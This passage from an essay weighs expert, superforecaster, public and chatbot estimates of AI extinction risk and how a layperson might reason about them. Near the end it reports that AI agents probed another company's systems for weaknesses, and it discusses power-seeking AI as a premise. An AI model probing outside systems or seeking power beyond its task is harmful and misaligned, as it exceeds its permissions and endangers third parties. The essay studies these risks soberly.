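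AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, but its FAQ still lists the results as "coming soon". Other newer surveys ask different questions. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but a person could favour that whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%. The most useful recent figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from a survey of May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance that by 2100 AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

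### Superforecasters, the public and chatbots

The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and a 2.13% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity. Superforecasters have the best records on short-term questions, but nobody knows whether that skill extends to this one. In the 2026 survey, they gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with the experts' 62%. So they expect AI to cause serious harm but doubt that it will cause extinction. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% in March 2026, with AI accounting for about 3 of those percentage points.

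The public sounds more worried. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September poll of 2,064 Americans in which 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The poll came in the same month as headlines such as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, and Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines alone can raise concern. "Moderate" is also hard to turn into a probability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the public gave only a 35% chance to the event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, far lower than the experts' estimate. It would be odd for the public to think the destruction of humanity more likely than experts do but a large accident less likely, so the poll answers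 probably overstate what people believe.

Public opinion has the advantage of drawing on many people's judgments, but people who watch the same news will share some errors. It matters more for deciding what governments may legitimately do than for estimating how large the danger is.

A layperson could also ask a chatbot. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the models learned from overlapping text, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. More expensive models gave higher figures, from about 7% at the bottom of the price range to 13% at the top. Kauk suggests this could reflect greater capability, but doesn't claim to have shown it. Someone who reads the survey of researchers and then asks a chatbot is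 probably getting some of the same opinions twice.

### How far the candidates differ

| Fallback belief | Figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders (2026) | 25% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 |
| Sceptics who expect slow change (2023) | 0.12% | Existential catastrophe by 2100 |
| Failed predictions of doom | 0.5% to 8% (invented counts) | The next such prediction coming true |
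| AI researchers (2023), asked about AI advances | 5% median, 16.2% mean | Extinction or similar disempowerment |
| AI researchers (2023), asked about loss of control | 10% median | The same |
| AI experts (2026) | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 |
| Superforecasters (2022) | 0.38% | Extinction by 2100 |
| Superforecasters (2022) | 2.13% | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 |
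| Metaculus users (2026) | About 3% | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 |
| US public (2026) | 63% say the risk is at least moderate | AI destroying humanity |
| Language models (2026) | 10% | Extinction or similar disempowerment |

The format of the answer also matters. In the tournament's survey of the public, people gave far lower figures as odds than as percentages. Grace and colleagues warn that examples of low probabilities might lower researchers' answers too. Examples can also pull answers towards a particular figure. A critic of the tournament noticed that its background material listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%.

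None of this settles which row a layperson should pick, so she may prefer to suspend judgement and state a range. The range has to be narrow enough to be informative. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), and a range that includes both excludes almost nothing. Group estimates are a better guide than individual ones because a single outlier can't set the limits. If she gives equal weight to the superforecasters' 0.38%, the researchers' 5% and the safety leaders' 25%, the ordinary average is about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme high figures less influence, is equivalent to a probability of about 4%.

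That is roughly how one arrives at a range of 1% to 10%, though the ends are a judgement call. Someone who cares most about forecasting records could reasonably lower the bottom to 0.4%, and someone who thinks safety researchers understand the problem best could raise the top to 25%. A range may also let her avoid committing herself. It is most useful when she has a decision to make and can check whether she would make the same choice at both ends.

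### Why ignorance does not favour the comfortable answer

Many people who decline to judge arguments about AI end up believing that everything will be fine. That is a view too, even if they feel they haven't formed one, and they usually have arguments for it, such as that AI is only a tool or that people always panic about new technology. Someone who can't judge whether AI systems would seek power also can't judge whether they would remain tools.

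Suppose a layperson puts the risk at 5% and hears five arguments for danger and five for safety, and that each argument she accepts multiplies or divides her odds by 1.4, the rough figure from the experiments on lay audiences. She stays at 5% whether she accepts all ten or refuses all ten. But selective refusal moves her estimate even though the arguments are balanced. She falls to about 1% if she refuses only the arguments for danger, and rises to about 22% if she refuses only the arguments for safety.

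A defender of the comfortable answer can say that the burden of proof lies with whoever predicts a break with the past. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary made this point, noting that nobody has yet built AI that surpasses people or any technology that could kill everyone. This is a fair reason to start with a low probability, but it is still an argument, and it depends on which precedents matter. Someone who accepts it has no principled reason to ignore the concerned group's precedent, the large animals that died out after people arrived.

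Knowing nothing about AI risk isn't a reason to think catastrophe likely either. If someone gives every possible outcome an equal chance, her answer depends on how she lists the outcomes. Catastrophe gets 50% if she lists only whether it happens or not, but 67% if she lists people being extinct, alive but powerless, or alive and in charge, because the first two are both catastrophes.

### Gut feelings that lag behind

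Carlsmith returned to the subject in a 2023 essay, *Predictable Updating about AI Risk*. He had already written down a probability of more than 10%, but the danger often felt abstract to him. When more capable language models appeared, he became more worried at a gut level, even though he had expected roughly that kind of progress. He thinks many people will have the same experience and should worry now about as much as they expect to worry later.

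As with the unread papers, a consistent person's current estimate must match the average of her possible future ones. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will do most office jobs by 2035. She expects to put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it does and at 1% if it doesn't. Her estimate today should be 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 1%, or 8.6%. If she says 1% because the subject feels like science fiction, she is ignoring the 40% chance that she will later put the risk at 20%.

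This is hard to reconcile with Alexander's policy of keeping an old view when one can't answer an argument against it. A person may feel calm because she rightly distrusts a bad argument, or because a forecast she accepts hasn't affected her feelings. She can try to tell which by imagining the forecast coming true. If merely seeing it happen would change how she feels about the danger, her present calm doesn't reflect any doubt about the argument.

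Carlsmith's advice applies only to changes of mind that a person expects to be reasonable, since people also change their minds out of panic or to follow fashion. The advice also works in both directions, so someone who expects years of using helpful, harmless AI systems to reassure her should be a little less worried today.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to estimate a probability. Insurers estimate the chance of a car crash from records of many similar crashes, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count. Astronomers can calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth because they have a well-tested theory of how it moves, but nobody has such a theory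 of AI and society. The third way is to rely on forecasters' judgement, but nobody can measure their skill at this task.

Ordinary forecasting records don't solve the last problem because they contain too few rare events. Suppose two forecasters have excellent records on elections and inflation, but one gives each of 100 independent disasters a 1% chance and the other gives each 0.01%. If none of the disasters happens, the second forecaster looks better, but only by a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, even though their estimates differ a hundredfold.

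Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments owe people reasons for restricting their freedom, and that a risk estimate reasonable people can reject is a weak reason. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones.

AI Impacts responds to similar objections in its FAQ. It agrees that researchers' guesses are not reliable forecasts, but points out that a government has to guess anyway, because deciding to rush or regulate a technology is implicitly a bet on how large the benefits and harms will be. An informed guess that everyone can see may be better than one an official never states.

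Both sides are partly right. Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against a law that would be sensible if the risk were 10% and absurd if it were 2%, when nobody can tell which figure is closer. But their argument doesn't show that the risk is small, because it undermines an estimate of 0.1% as much as one of 10%. A layperson who uses it only to dismiss the higher figure is again refusing arguments selectively.

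### Belief and action

She may not need an exact figure to act. Suppose two policies would each cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. One is mandatory safety testing that costs $10 billion, and the other is a long halt to AI development that costs $50 trillion in lost growth and medicine. With eight billion people alive, the cost per expected life saved would be as follows.

| Estimate of the risk | Safety testing | Long halt |
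|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | $10,400 | $52 million |
| 1% | $1,250 | $6.3 million |
| 10% | $125 | $625,000 |

If society is willing to pay up to $2 million to save a life, the testing is worthwhile at every estimate in the table, including the sceptics', but the halt is worthwhile only at 10%. The costs and benefits are invented, and a layperson who declines to judge the arguments would have to ask someone else whether testing reduces the risk. But the example shows why people whose estimates of the danger differ tenfold can support some of the same precautions, and why they will fight over the expensive ones. *The Economics of p(doom)* instead examines how high a probability of doom a benevolent planner should tolerate in exchange for faster growth.

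The public's views on policy are easier to interpret than its views on the risk. In the September poll, 48% wanted a pause in AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten want AI kept under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want development slowed but not stopped.

Multiplying a probability by the size of the harm can go wrong when the probability is tiny. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the man can give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected gain is 1,000 days, so it seems Pascal should hand over the wallet. If he has further doubts, the mugger can promise more. Alexander lists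 Pascal's mugging alongside the simulation and doomsday arguments.

If the probability is anywhere near 1%, it is too high to dismiss all concern about AI as a case of Pascal's mugging, as people sometimes do. People insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that in any given year. Even the sceptics' 0.12% amounts to nearly ten million expected deaths among people now alive. The label fits much better when someone asks for money because a project has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction and 10 quadrillion people might live in the future. That works out at 10,000 expected lives. If the chance were one in a quadrillion, it would be ten, and nobody can tell those two probabilities apart. When someone makes a request like this, Alexander's refusal to act on an argument he can't answer seems right.

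### What events can teach someone who refuses arguments

Someone who declines to judge the arguments can still learn from events. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* notes that OpenAI published a collection of new mathematical results in October 2026, and AI systems have now solved long-standing open problems. The researchers in the 2023 survey had expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve such problems or produce publishable theorems. A layperson can see, without following the proofs, that specialists underestimated how fast this ability would arrive.

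She can use the experts' two conditional estimates to turn this into a number without judging any argument about danger. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities and she gave rapid progress a 30% chance, her probability that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity would be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%. If she raises that 30% to 70% because of the results in mathematics and elsewhere, it becomes 7.6%. She still relies on the experts for the 2% and the 10%, but she changes the probability of rapid progress based on what she has seen.

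Some events help show whether AI systems will act against people's wishes. In September, The Express Tribune carried a report that rogue OpenAI agents had probed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for weaknesses two months before a major hack. This is some evidence for Carlsmith's premise that some systems will seek power in harmful ways, but its strength depends on what the developers had told the agents to do. An agent would be dangerous if it probed another company's systems because its task seemed to require it, but it might not be seeking power.

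Other events are more reassuring. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most advanced models. Whether or not the order was wise, it shows that a government can act within days against a leading company, which supports the critics who expect people to respond before it is too late. Someone who counts the rogue agents as evidence but ignores the order is being selective, like someone who refuses only one side's arguments.

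She should also ask how surprising an event was. If she gave it a probability of P(E) beforehand, Bayes' rule implies that seeing it happen can multiply her probability of catastrophe by at most 1 / P(E). Suppose she puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% and agrees with the experts that there is a 62% chance of an AI disaster that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. If that disaster happens, it should raise her estimate to no more than about 8%, even if it dominates the news.
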